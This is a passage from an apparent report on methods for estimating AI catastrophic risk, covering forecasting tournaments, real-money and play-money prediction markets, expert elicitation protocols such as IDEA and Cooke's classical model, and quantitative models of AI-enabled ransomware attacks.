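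A simple rule based on p-values would have predicted which findings replicated about as well as the market did. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less, meaning that chance alone would rarely have produced so strong a result, replicated about 74% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Predicting that only the first group would replicate would therefore have been right about 73% of the time. Participants could look up the p-values in the original papers, but whatever else they knew apparently didn't make the market's predictions correct more often than the rule's.

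The participants were also too optimistic as a group, and trading did not correct this. The average market price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate and the average survey answer implied 61%, but only 49% did. The market was much more reliable when it predicted that a finding would not replicate, and 28 of its 31 predictions of failure were correct.

### How far the results apply to AI risk

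The Good Judgment Project's questions covered much shorter periods than most questions about AI risk. In the first two years, they stayed open for an average of 102 days and never for more than 14 months. Even over these periods, forecasts were much less accurate when the outcome was further away. In the second year, superforecasters scored 0.07 in a question's last week but 0.25 in its first. Untrained people working alone scored 0.46 in the first week, close to the 0.5 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Nobody can tell from these scores how much skill would remain on a question about 2035, or which method would use it best.

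The best methods also depended on feedback. The project could weight forecasters and select superforecasters only because it had already scored them, and Atanasov says about twenty questions gave a useful record. An organisation could score its panel on twenty short-term questions about AI within a year and use the scores to weight members' forecasts on similar questions, but it would be guessing that the same people are best at estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Atanasov and colleagues list long-term trends and rare events among the subjects still to be tested.

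Tournament forecasters could also use past frequencies, which forecasters of AI catastrophes mostly lack. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, and they could look up that frequency for deaths in the South China Sea. For a loss of control over an AI system that kills thousands of people, forecasters would first have to agree on which events count as similar, and even a well-trained panel could start from figures that differ a hundredfold.

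The results apply best to questions like those in the tournament, such as whether a company will release a certain model by June or whether a parliament will pass an AI bill this year. For these, an organisation has good reason to choose forecasters by their records, let them argue in small teams, and average their latest private forecasts. If it prefers a market and expects few traders, it should use an automated market maker.

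## Prediction markets in use and their limits for catastrophic risk

Unlike the tournament's markets, the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi take real-money bets, and they now handle billions of dollars a month, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). About 90% of Kalshi's trading is on sport, but elections have also drawn enough money to show how well large markets can perform. A contract on an AI catastrophe would be much harder to price because it could run for decades, attract few traders and, in the worst case, never pay out.

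### The 2024 US election

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the campaign. Just before election night, the eventual outcome was priced above 50% in 93% of markets on PredictIt, a small exchange that caps each trader at $850 per contract, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, ranked the three exchanges the other way round. They averaged daily Brier scores (0 to 1) over the final month and compared the markets with statistical models based on polls:

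| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven battleground states | House districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.241 (24 districts) |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.192 (24 districts) |

Both rankings can be right because they measure different things. Clinton and Huang gave every market equal weight, and Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many niche markets, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that these markets were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt remained more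 accurate than both.

Counting correct calls also ignores the probability that each price implied. A perfectly calibrated exchange that priced the more likely side of 100 contracts at 67% would be right about 67 times. That looks poor beside 93%, but the questions were harder.

The Brier scores have a different weakness, because all the daily forecasts for the presidency were about one event. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5%, while the models stayed near 50%. If Harris had won, Polymarket would have scored about 0.35 and the models still about 0.25. The seven states add less evidence than seven independent results would, because Trump won them all and a single polling error could have affected every one. In the 2022 midterm elections, FiveThirtyEight's model beat Polymarket, PredictIt and Manifold, according to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*.

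Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, object to averaging daily Brier scores because a flawed model scores better if its errors favour the eventual winner. In 2024, Silver Bulletin's model predicted that Harris's polls would rise after her party's convention. When they didn't, the model raised Trump's chances for two weeks before its forecast drifted back. Because Trump won, that mistake would have improved the model's score on those days.

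Another test is whether a trader who trusted a model could have profited by betting against the market. Crane and Strumpf found that such a trader would have lost 92% to 100% of the money they bet against Kalshi on the presidency. But nearly all of those bets would have been on Harris, so this test also depends on one result.

The House district markets are the most similar of these to a contract on an obscure AI risk. Kalshi opened them six days before the election, and they drew only $236,000 in total. Kalshi's score on them was 0.241, barely better than saying 50% every time, and a trader who bet on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have earned 58 cents per dollar. Crane and Strumpf suspect that too little money was at stake to attract good traders, but they acknowledge that the sample is too small to rule out bad luck. Other evidence on trading volume is mixed. Clinton and Huang found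 that heavier trading did not improve accuracy once they controlled for the type of market. The 2026 Asterisk analysis found an improvement only in markets that lasted at least 90 days.

Still, most forecasters don't improve on a market price they have been shown. *The copier line* examines 527 entries on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares language models with human forecasters. On the benchmark's market questions, 442 of the entries did significantly worse than they would have by copying the price. The median superforecaster forecast did slightly better than the price.

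### How to read a price

Even an informative market price may need correcting before it can be used as a probability. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, while weather contracts at the same price paid out about 69% of the time.

Le summarises such errors with a slope, b, on the log odds. Ignoring any general lean towards "yes" or "no", the corrected odds are the price's odds raised to the power b. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%. The average slope on Kalshi was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before. At 1.32, a price of 10% corresponds to a probability of about 5%. The same formula would turn a price of 3% into about 1%, but that estimate is unreliable because Le left out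 prices below 5 cents.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found the same pattern in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost a large share of their money on average, because the events happened much less often than the prices implied. A catastrophe contract would normally trade in this range.

### Scores on AI questions

Metaculus has published scores for AI questions, but it is a prediction poll, not a market. In 2023, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 for the community's median on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. A formula that gave more weight to forecasters with good records and moved the result further from 50% scored 0.182. Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25.

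That baseline is easy to beat if most questions resolve the same way. On Manifold, about 32% of AI markets have resolved "Yes", so always forecasting 32% would score 0.217. If Metaculus's questions were similar, its community's score of 0.207 barely beat the base rate. But Metaculus calculated that even perfectly calibrated forecasts would score worse than 0.207 on its questions nearly a quarter of the time. With only 64 questions, we can't tell whether the questions were difficult or the forecasters were mediocre.

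Manifold is a market, though it mostly uses play money. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* measures how far its prices cut the Brier score below that of always stating the topic's base rate. The average reduction was:

| | 3 days after opening | Halfway | 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (4,215 markets) | 17% | 31% | 64% |
| AI safety (464 markets) | 11% | 28% | 66% |

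These figures are provisional. A reader pointed out that the analysis selected markets by their final number of traders and their actual lifespan, which nobody could know at the time of the forecasts. The author agreed and decided to withdraw the post and rework it. If the figures are roughly right, prices on new AI safety markets add little to the base rate and become useful mainly when the answer is nearly known.

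The real-money exchanges have so far provided little useful information about AI. Asterisk counted dozens of AI markets with $25 million in trades, mostly about which company would have the best model on a given date. It judged them too low in quality to inform any decision, but did not score their accuracy separately. Sarma and colleagues note that platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions, but that this calibration may not carry over to distant, loosely defined questions such as when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

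### Why a wrong price can last for years

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening within ten years and the contract trades at 3 cents. A trader who knows this can pay 97 cents for a "no" share, which will pay out 99 cents on average. The expected gain is 2 cents over ten years, or about 0.2% a year. In a savings account earning 4% a year, the 97 cents would grow to $1.44 over the same period.

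The table shows how high the price must go before betting against the event beats that savings account, for someone who is sure that the probability is 1%:

| Time until the contract settles | Price needed |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3% |
| 1 year | 4.8% |
| 5 years | 19% |
| 10 years | 33% |

The price will rise that far only if somebody wants to buy. But people who hold the correct view have no reason to push it down, and they would buy only if the ten-year price fell below 0.7 cents, so they stay out of the market.

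*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) summarises research on how prices are distorted when bets tie up traders' money for a long time. In 2012, Werner Antweiler showed that this pushes prices towards 50%, because the cheaper side of a bet ties up less money. If a contract is worth 20 cents, a pricing error of 2 cents offers a buyer a return of about 11% but a seller only 2.5%. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen then found this bias in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange. Prices were fairly well calibrated shortly before a contract expired but significantly biased for events further off.

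The obvious fix is to pay traders interest on the money they tie up. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, too recently for anyone to measure the effect on long contracts. Maresca therefore simulated four-day and two-year markets with language models as traders. Without interest, traders put 75% of their wealth into the four-day markets but only 17% into the two-year markets. Paying interest raised the two-year share to 62% and removed about 83% of the accuracy loss caused by the longer horizon.

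The bias that Maresca was trying to remove was small, though. The longer horizon distorted prices by only 0.72 percentage points, while Page and Clemen had found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points. Human traders may be less patient than language models, or the Intrade prices may have been worse partly because less was known so far ahead. An error of 0.72 points would still matter for an event with a 1% probability.

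Interest also helps only if it matches what traders could earn elsewhere. Suppose a trader expects 7% a year from shares and the exchange pays 4%. If the trader reinvests the interest in the same contract, betting against the ten-year catastrophe becomes worthwhile only when the price of betting on it reaches about 25%.

### Contracts that nobody can collect on

Paying interest to traders wouldn't fix a market on human extinction. If extinction doesn't happen, a "yes" share is worthless, and if it does, nobody is left to pay or be paid. Someone who puts extinction by 2100 at 20% therefore has no more financial reason to buy than someone who puts it at 0.1%, so we couldn't infer what people believe from a price of zero.

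We would also learn very little from a price of 3 cents. Anyone who bet against extinction would collect in every future where money still mattered, but they would have to tie up 97 cents until 2100 to gain 3 cents, a return of about 0.04% a year.

The problem is milder for lesser catastrophes. If a trader thinks that an event has a 2% chance, and that the exchange would have only a 40% chance of paying out afterwards, a "yes" share that pays $1 is worth 0.8 cents to them. Doubt about payment pushes the price down, while the cost of tying up money tends to push it up. Nobody has measured either effect for AI catastrophes, so there is no sound way to correct a price for them.

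In a private bet on extinction, the sceptic can pay first, giving a worried person $100 today in return for a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. But the worried person could borrow from a bank instead, and wouldn't have to repay that loan after an extinction either. They have no reason to offer the sceptic more than the bank's interest rate, so the terms would reflect their credit more than the risk of extinction.

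### Manipulation and following the price

An AI company might want to lower a prediction market's price on an AI catastrophe while a parliament debates a safety law, and a campaign group might want to raise it. Economists have often argued that such manipulation fails because other traders profit by correcting the price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets. They randomly raised each market's price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or left it unchanged, and then tracked the prices.

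Other traders undid part of the price change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders, more activity, or a matching question on another site that gave people an independent estimate.

Markets on AI catastrophes would usually lack these protections. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that in each month of the second half of 2024, more than half of the questions Manifold resolved had fewer than 12 forecasters. Raising a price by 5 percentage points makes little difference for an election at 50%, but it would more than double the implied probability of a catastrophe, from 3% to 8%. Rasooly and Rozzi think the price changes they made may have lasted because the new prices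 still looked plausible. Almost any low price would look plausible for a risk on which experts' estimates differ a hundredfold.

A false price may last partly because traders treat it as evidence, as people do with others' choices in an information cascade. Clinton and Huang found frequent short-term reversals in the 2024 presidential markets, a sign that traders were reacting to price movements as well as to news. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Trump contract and a Harris contract didn't add up to $1, which left easy profits that no one had taken.

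*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes one such reversal on Polymarket. Trump's price jumped by 11 points around the June debate with Biden, but four hours later it was only 2 points above its starting level. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price jumped by the same amount and stayed up. An official who checked the price just after each event could not have told from it which jump would last, so the average price over several days is a safer guide than the latest trade.

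A public price can also change the outcome it forecasts. If a catastrophe contract rises to 15% and governments respond with strict controls, the catastrophe may never happen. The price would then score poorly because governments had acted on it to prevent the catastrophe.

### Conditional markets and policy

A conditional market is meant to estimate what a policy would do. One contract pays if a catastrophe happens after a law passes, and another pays if it happens without the law. Traders get their money back on the contract whose condition isn't met. The gap between the two prices doesn't measure the effect of the law, because the circumstances that lead a government to pass it can also affect the risk of catastrophe.

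Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out alarming or calm over the next few years. In the alarming case, the risk of a catastrophe is 20% without a licensing law and 12% with one. In the calm case, it is 2% without the law and 1% with it. The law lowers the risk in both cases and would cut the average risk from 11% to 6.5%. But the government is much more likely to pass the law in the alarming case (80%) than in the calm one (10%).

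Accurate conditional markets would then put the risk at 10.8% if the law passes and 5.3% if it doesn't. Traders know that the law's passing would be a sign of alarming news, so their prices reflect the news as well as the law. A minister who took the difference as the effect of the law would wrongly conclude that it roughly doubles the danger.

More trading wouldn't help, because the prices already correctly estimate the risk if the law passes or fails, which is different from the law's effect on the risk. If the government decided by lottery, the prices would be 6.5% and 11%, but parliaments are unlikely to choose AI laws that way. The problem shrinks if traders already know everything that will influence the decision, as they might on the day before a vote. Organisers who use a poll instead can ask forecasters to suppose that the law passed for reasons unrelated to the danger. There is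 little experience with conditional questions, since Asterisk reports that Metaculus tried them but institutions have not taken them up.

### Wording

Traders bet on how a contract will settle, which may differ from what its title suggests. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI settle according to Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between them. So the prices forecast those votes, even if a company reads them as forecasts of technical ability.

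A contract on an AI catastrophe has the added problem that judges must decide whether AI caused it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a power grid run partly by AI fails and costs $1 billion, and a 40% chance that the judges would blame the AI if it did. A contract that pays $1 if both happen is worth 4 cents. If lawyers persuade traders that the judges will take a broader view of cause, the price could double without any change in the danger.

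Insider trading and disputes over settlement have caused a good deal of trouble on the large exchanges. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Mantic Monday* (2026) that the exchanges handled the disputes roughly as well as they could, and that insider trading hurts other traders but makes prices more accurate. Insider trading may improve prices on a model's release date, which employees know in advance, but it helps less with a catastrophe that nobody inside the company expects.

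### Nearer questions

Many of these problems ease if people bet on something that will settle within a year. But splitting a ten-year catastrophe question into yearly ones doesn't work well. A 1% risk over ten years is about 0.1% a year, and Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent, which implies a 1% chance, so even a trade at that price would overstate the risk tenfold. Short-term questions have to be about more common events that might give warning of a catastrophe, such as smaller accidents or results on tests of dangerous abilities.

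Such questions don't always attract traders. In 2021, Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which drew an average of only $8,000 each. One of them, on whether German cases would exceed 35,000, stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit and resolved "Yes". Asterisk lists this as one of several big misses, though events priced at 3% should sometimes happen.

The conclusion can also depend on which warning signs forecasters are asked about. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, paid Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress, and by June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. An organisation that asked only about benchmarks would have concluded that AI was moving faster than expected, while one that asked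 only about papers would have concluded that it was moving more slowly.

Someone must also estimate how much the near-term event changes the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a market gives a 40% chance that a model will pass a test of dangerous biological knowledge this year. A panel puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.3% if it passes and 0.1% if it doesn't, so the overall risk is 0.18%. Correcting the market's figure to 50% would raise the overall risk only to 0.2%, but correcting the panel's 0.3% to 3% would raise it to 1.26%. The market can supply a good estimate for the test, but most of the uncertainty is in the panel's two estimates, which no market can settle in time to be useful.

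## Elicitation workshops and tests of expert calibration

A risk modeller usually has to ask experts to estimate the probability that criminals using AI will break into a company's network. The organisers of a structured elicitation workshop must decide how the experts should talk to each other and whether to give some experts' answers more weight. Researchers in other fields have tested both choices on questions with known answers.

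### The IDEA protocol

IDEA is the most common form of estimate-talk-estimate in AI risk modelling. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* explains that the experts see the group's first estimates before discussing them. The organisers average the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree.

To estimate a quantity under the protocol, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asking for a range makes people less overconfident.

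Suppose an expert estimates that 30% of a gang's attacks get into the target's network, and is 70% confident that the true figure is between 20% and 50%. To compare this with other experts' answers, the organisers can rescale every range to the same level of confidence. For 90% confidence, they multiply the distance from this expert's estimate to each end of the range by 90/70, which gives a range of about 17% to 56%. If the expert is well calibrated, about nine in ten such ranges should contain the true figure.

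In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people in eight groups to estimate the outcomes of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, then scored the estimates against what happened. Group averages were nearly always more accurate than individual estimates, as averages usually are. Both individual and group estimates improved after discussion, partly because people had cleared up what the questions meant. This is some evidence that IDEA is more accurate than averaging independent estimates, but, as in many Delphi experiments, some of the gain may have come from thinking again rather than from the discussion.

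*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* adds that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies. The scan's own participants instead used the protocol to score a list of emerging issues. Thirty-three people did the same for AI and national security in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*. Such scores can help an organisation decide what to look into, but their accuracy can't be checked against outcomes.

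### Testing experts on known answers

IDEA normally gives every expert equal weight. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether to weight experts by their performance instead. The best-known way to do so is the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, in which experts answer both the questions the organisers care about and test questions to which only the organisers know the answers. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the method as fairly demanding to carry out.

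Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten test quantities, and only five of the true values fall inside them. A calibrated expert would get five or fewer less than 0.2% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Getting eight would be much weaker evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated expert would get eight or fewer about 26% of the time.

Cooke's test is a little finer. For each quantity, experts give a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 95% chance of falling below. These three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Here are two invented experts with ten questions each:

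| | Below the range | Range, under the median | Range, over the median | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Lena | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Omar | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 |

The score comes from measuring how far the actual shares, s, are from the expected shares, p:

2 × (number of questions) × the sum of s × ln(s/p)

This gives 1.5 for Lena and 10.6 for Omar. By the usual statistical approximation, a calibrated expert would have a 68% chance of getting a value at least as high as Lena's and a 1.4% chance of getting one at least as high as Omar's. These probabilities are their calibration scores.

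The model also scores experts on informativeness, which is higher when their ranges are narrower, because scoring calibration alone would reward uselessly wide ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. If Omar is twice as informative as Lena and his calibration score is above the cutoff, Lena still gets 96% of the weight, because her calibration score is almost 50 times his. In practice, the model's answer is therefore often based on only one or two members of a panel.

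### Whether weighting is worth it

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reported that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when the same test questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result. Reusing the questions favors performance weights, so Colson and Cooke also split the questions, setting the weights with one part and scoring the combined forecast on the rest.

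Performance weighting was less well calibrated than equal weighting on the questions held back from setting the weights. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, its calibration score was about three quarters of the score for equal weighting. But its ranges were about twice as informative, and the product of its calibration and informativeness scores was higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 1,000 times.

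The choice of weighting depends on whether the user would give up some calibration for narrower ranges. Equal weighting tends to give wide ranges because it keeps the experts' disagreements. An engineer choosing between two pumps may prefer a narrower range, but for a regulator who wants to know how bad an AI-enabled attack could get, a range that is too narrow is the more dangerous error. For catastrophic risks, I would therefore give calibration more importance than it has in the product of the calibration and information scores.

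Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe made a broader objection in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015).

They argued that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring much benefit, because expertise is so hard to measure reliably and validly. Someone who is good at estimating last year's figures may not be good at answering the question that prompted the workshop.

Differences between experts' scores don't seem to be pure luck, though. If they were, shuffling answers between the members of a panel should make little difference to the scores. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) created 1,000 shuffled panels for each of 44 studies and found that the real experts were significantly better calibrated than the shuffled ones. This supports the idea that some experts are consistently better calibrated than others, at least within one set of questions. It doesn't show whether their calibration carries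 over to questions of a different kind, which was Bolger and Rowe's worry.

Organisers can also combine the two methods by running IDEA and then weighting the experts by performance. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues did this with ecological questions and found that the weights can improve IDEA's estimates, but that nobody can be sure in advance that they will.

For AI, the main difficulty is finding good test questions. A panel on cybercrime could estimate figures from a ransomware report that is about to come out, but an expert can be well calibrated about last year's ransomware without knowing what a more capable AI would change. An organiser could calculate the panel's result twice, once weighting the experts equally and once weighting them by their test performance. If the two results would lead to different decisions, the decision-maker should know that the choice depends on which experts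 to trust.

### A two-hour pilot on malware

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA on one step of a cyberattack. Experts estimated the chance that a criminal group already inside a large company's systems would succeed in creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had estimated this chance at 25% without AI. The experts then estimated it again for five hypothetical AIs, each defined by the hardest tasks it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles.

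The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each level: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Experts worked in two separate groups. Seven people finished, but the organisers excluded two who had misread the question, leaving five. Conversations after the workshop confirmed the misreadings, so the five-minute discussions had not been enough to correct them.

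The published estimates make it possible to see what discussion changed. These are the averages for the five experts, three in Group A and two in Group B:

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 31%, 28% | 25%, 26% |
| 42 minutes | 44%, 42% | 29%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 39% | 30%, 30% |
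| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52%, 58% | 34%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 72% | 38%, 38% |

Most people hardly changed their estimates. Of the 29 estimates, including those from two other people who answered only the first two questions, 22 changed by 3 percentage points or less. The biggest change was on the easiest task, where someone whose groupmates had both said about 25% went from 75% to 30%. On the hardest task, the five experts' average went from 57% to 58%, so the organisers would have published nearly the same figure without the final discussion.

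The two groups ended with very different estimates. Group A thought an AI that solved hard puzzles would greatly help criminal groups, because many of them lack technical skill. Group B thought that solving puzzles proved little, because real malware development is messier. On the four-hour task, discussion narrowed the spread of Group A's answers from 20 points to 5, but the gap between the groups widened from 18 points to 25. The same happened in Buenos Aires, where disagreement shrank within the groups and grew between them.

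After the first task, even the "before" figures aren't independent, because each group had already discussed earlier tasks. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether a puzzle resembled a real network. With five people, we can't tell whether discussion created the split or the groups started with different kinds of expert. If all five had been in one group, they might have settled on one of the two views, and readers would have seen a much narrower range of estimates without knowing about the other view.

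The order of the tasks may also have affected the estimates. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks got steadily harder. Organisers could test for this by giving different experts the tasks in different orders.

### Fifty estimates for one ransomware model

Later that year, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) published a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked human experts to estimate the effect of AI in one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Language models playing experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. Of the 43 human experts invited, nine took part.

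The ransomware model has ten parameters. Four are quantities: the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the ransom, and the cost of recovery. The other six are the chances of succeeding at each step of an attack, given success at the step before. Each expert estimated every parameter for AI systems at five levels of capability, making 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, so each expert gave 200 numbers per round and 400 in total. The two rounds took weeks or months of part-time work. To reduce the burden, the organisers had left out any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

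Between the rounds, superforecasters led an online discussion in which the experts questioned each other's reasons. The discussion produced some evidence that averaging the experts' estimates can't. For instance, several experts expected AI to bring many new groups into ransomware, but others pointed out that the hardest part of joining the business isn't technical. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Many experts also found it hard to say what an AI's skill at hacking puzzles implied about the ransom negotiations.

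The experts' final estimates still differed considerably, especially for quantities, and they differed more as the imagined AI became more capable. The probabilities varied less, perhaps only because they can't go above 100%. A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, put a parameter at a third of its value without AI, and another gave the same estimate at all five levels of capability. Fifty estimates may be too many for people to think carefully about each one.

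Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 across experts and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. This does not test calibration, because the whole group could be wrong. An expert who had good evidence for confidently disagreeing with the group would also score poorly.

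*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that the organisers trained the experts with some simple calibration exercises but gave their answers equal weight when combining them. The results therefore don't depend on how well anyone scored on questions with known answers, and a reader can't tell from the ranges how often they would contain the truth. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

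### Does splitting a risk into parameters help?

Asking for ten parameters instead of one total makes each question easier, but the errors combine. Without AI, the six steps of the ransomware model have success rates of about 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and 30%. An attack that had to pass all six would succeed about 3.3% of the time. If the experts overstated every step's rate by a tenth, the overall rate would be 77% too high, because 1.1⁶ is 1.77.

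Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. When n parameters are multiplied, their errors on a logarithmic scale add up like the errors of n judges. If each error has standard deviation s and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the sum is ns² + n(n − 1)rs² in both cases.

Suppose that experts who estimate the total directly are typically off by a factor of 10. The table shows how accurate each parameter must be for the product to do equally well:

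| Number of parameters | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | factor of 3.2 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 1.8 |
| 10 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.3 |

Splitting a risk into four parts looks promising if experts can estimate each part to within a factor of two. Using ten parts works only if the errors are nearly unrelated or the estimates are very good. The errors are likely to be related, because an expert who overrates AI will tend to overrate how much it helps at every step.

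Experiments on ordinary quantities point to a similar conclusion. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported tests with 280 people and ten estimation problems. Splitting a problem into parts and multiplying the estimates for each part improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often reduced accuracy otherwise. The total damage from AI-enabled crime probably meets both conditions, so splitting it into parts may improve the estimate. The chance that an attacker completes one familiar step may not meet them, in which case splitting it further could make the estimate less accurate.

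At a 2026 workshop on risk modelling, 22 experts discussed how much detail a model should have. Jackson and colleagues report that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, while one with ten has 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, which is rarely justified, but estimating all 45 relationships would add more uncertain numbers. Participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data are so poor, and warned that it could give a false sense of accuracy. The workshop's evidence on this point is expert opinion rather than measurement, though it is consistent with how quickly the number of pairs grows.

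Breaking a risk into detailed steps can also leave out some of the ways it could happen. Suppose an attacker has three independent ways into a network, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 49%, but a model that lists only two of them gives 36%. An expert asked only whether the attacker would get in might have allowed for the third without being able to name it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore advises against splitting a step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

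The result also depends on whether a study multiplies the parameters before or after averaging across experts. If one expert thinks AI leaves each of five parameters unchanged and another thinks it doubles each of them, multiplying first gives totals of 1 and 32, which average 16.5. Averaging each parameter first gives 1.5⁵, or 7.6. The cyber study multiplies each expert's answers together first, which preserves the pattern that some experts are more worried than others about everything. It also means that the most worried experts can dominate the mean, much as they do when a panel averages small probabilities. For the ransomware model, the mean of the experts' combined estimate of total risk was above the 75th percentile of the distribution.

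Rare disasters also make the damage parameter hard to estimate. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $1 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme cases separately.

### Checking a model piece by piece

The best argument for splitting a risk into parts may be that people can check the parts. Nobody can run an experiment on total damage from AI-enabled attacks, but a trial can measure how much AI helps novices with one step, and a modeller can then replace the experts' guess with the result. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation. In the virus trial, a modeller would have replaced a median forecast of 27% with the measured 5.2%.

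Before the elicitation, the cyber project's organisers secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them, and gave all twelve to a security expert to review. The expert objected to all three false ones. This suggests that a knowledgeable reviewer can catch bad estimates about attacks that don't involve AI. But the check used only one reviewer, and it doesn't show whether anyone could spot a bad estimate about an AI that doesn't exist yet.

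Threat data could provide a harder test. The ransomware model implies that each group would carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities, and the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. If they see no such increase, something in the model is wrong. An increase would give the model some support, but it would be hard to show that AI was the cause because criminal tactics change at the same time.

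A model can also be useful before its estimate of total yearly damage is reliable. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different totals and still rank three safeguards in the same order. An official could use that ranking to decide where to spend a security budget. Deciding whether a risk is below a legal limit requires the total itself, which a model of a few attack scenarios will probably underestimate because it leaves out all the others.

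## Scenario planning and simulation games

Experts who fill in a risk model have to give numbers even when they have little to base them on. Scenario planners usually don't assign probabilities, so researchers can't calculate Brier scores for most scenarios.

### From a decision to a set of stories

Suppose a government has a new budget for AI security. Its planners start from the decision about how to spend it, because that determines which parts of the future matter. They list the forces that could affect the decision, such as the cost of training models, relations between the United States and China, and public opinion. Then they pick out the forces that matter most and are hardest to predict. In the scenario-axes technique, a standard version of the method, they choose two, which gives four combinations. Here they might ask whether the strongest AI stays with a few companies or becomes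 freely available, and whether governments share information about incidents. They write a detailed account of each combination and test every plan against all four:

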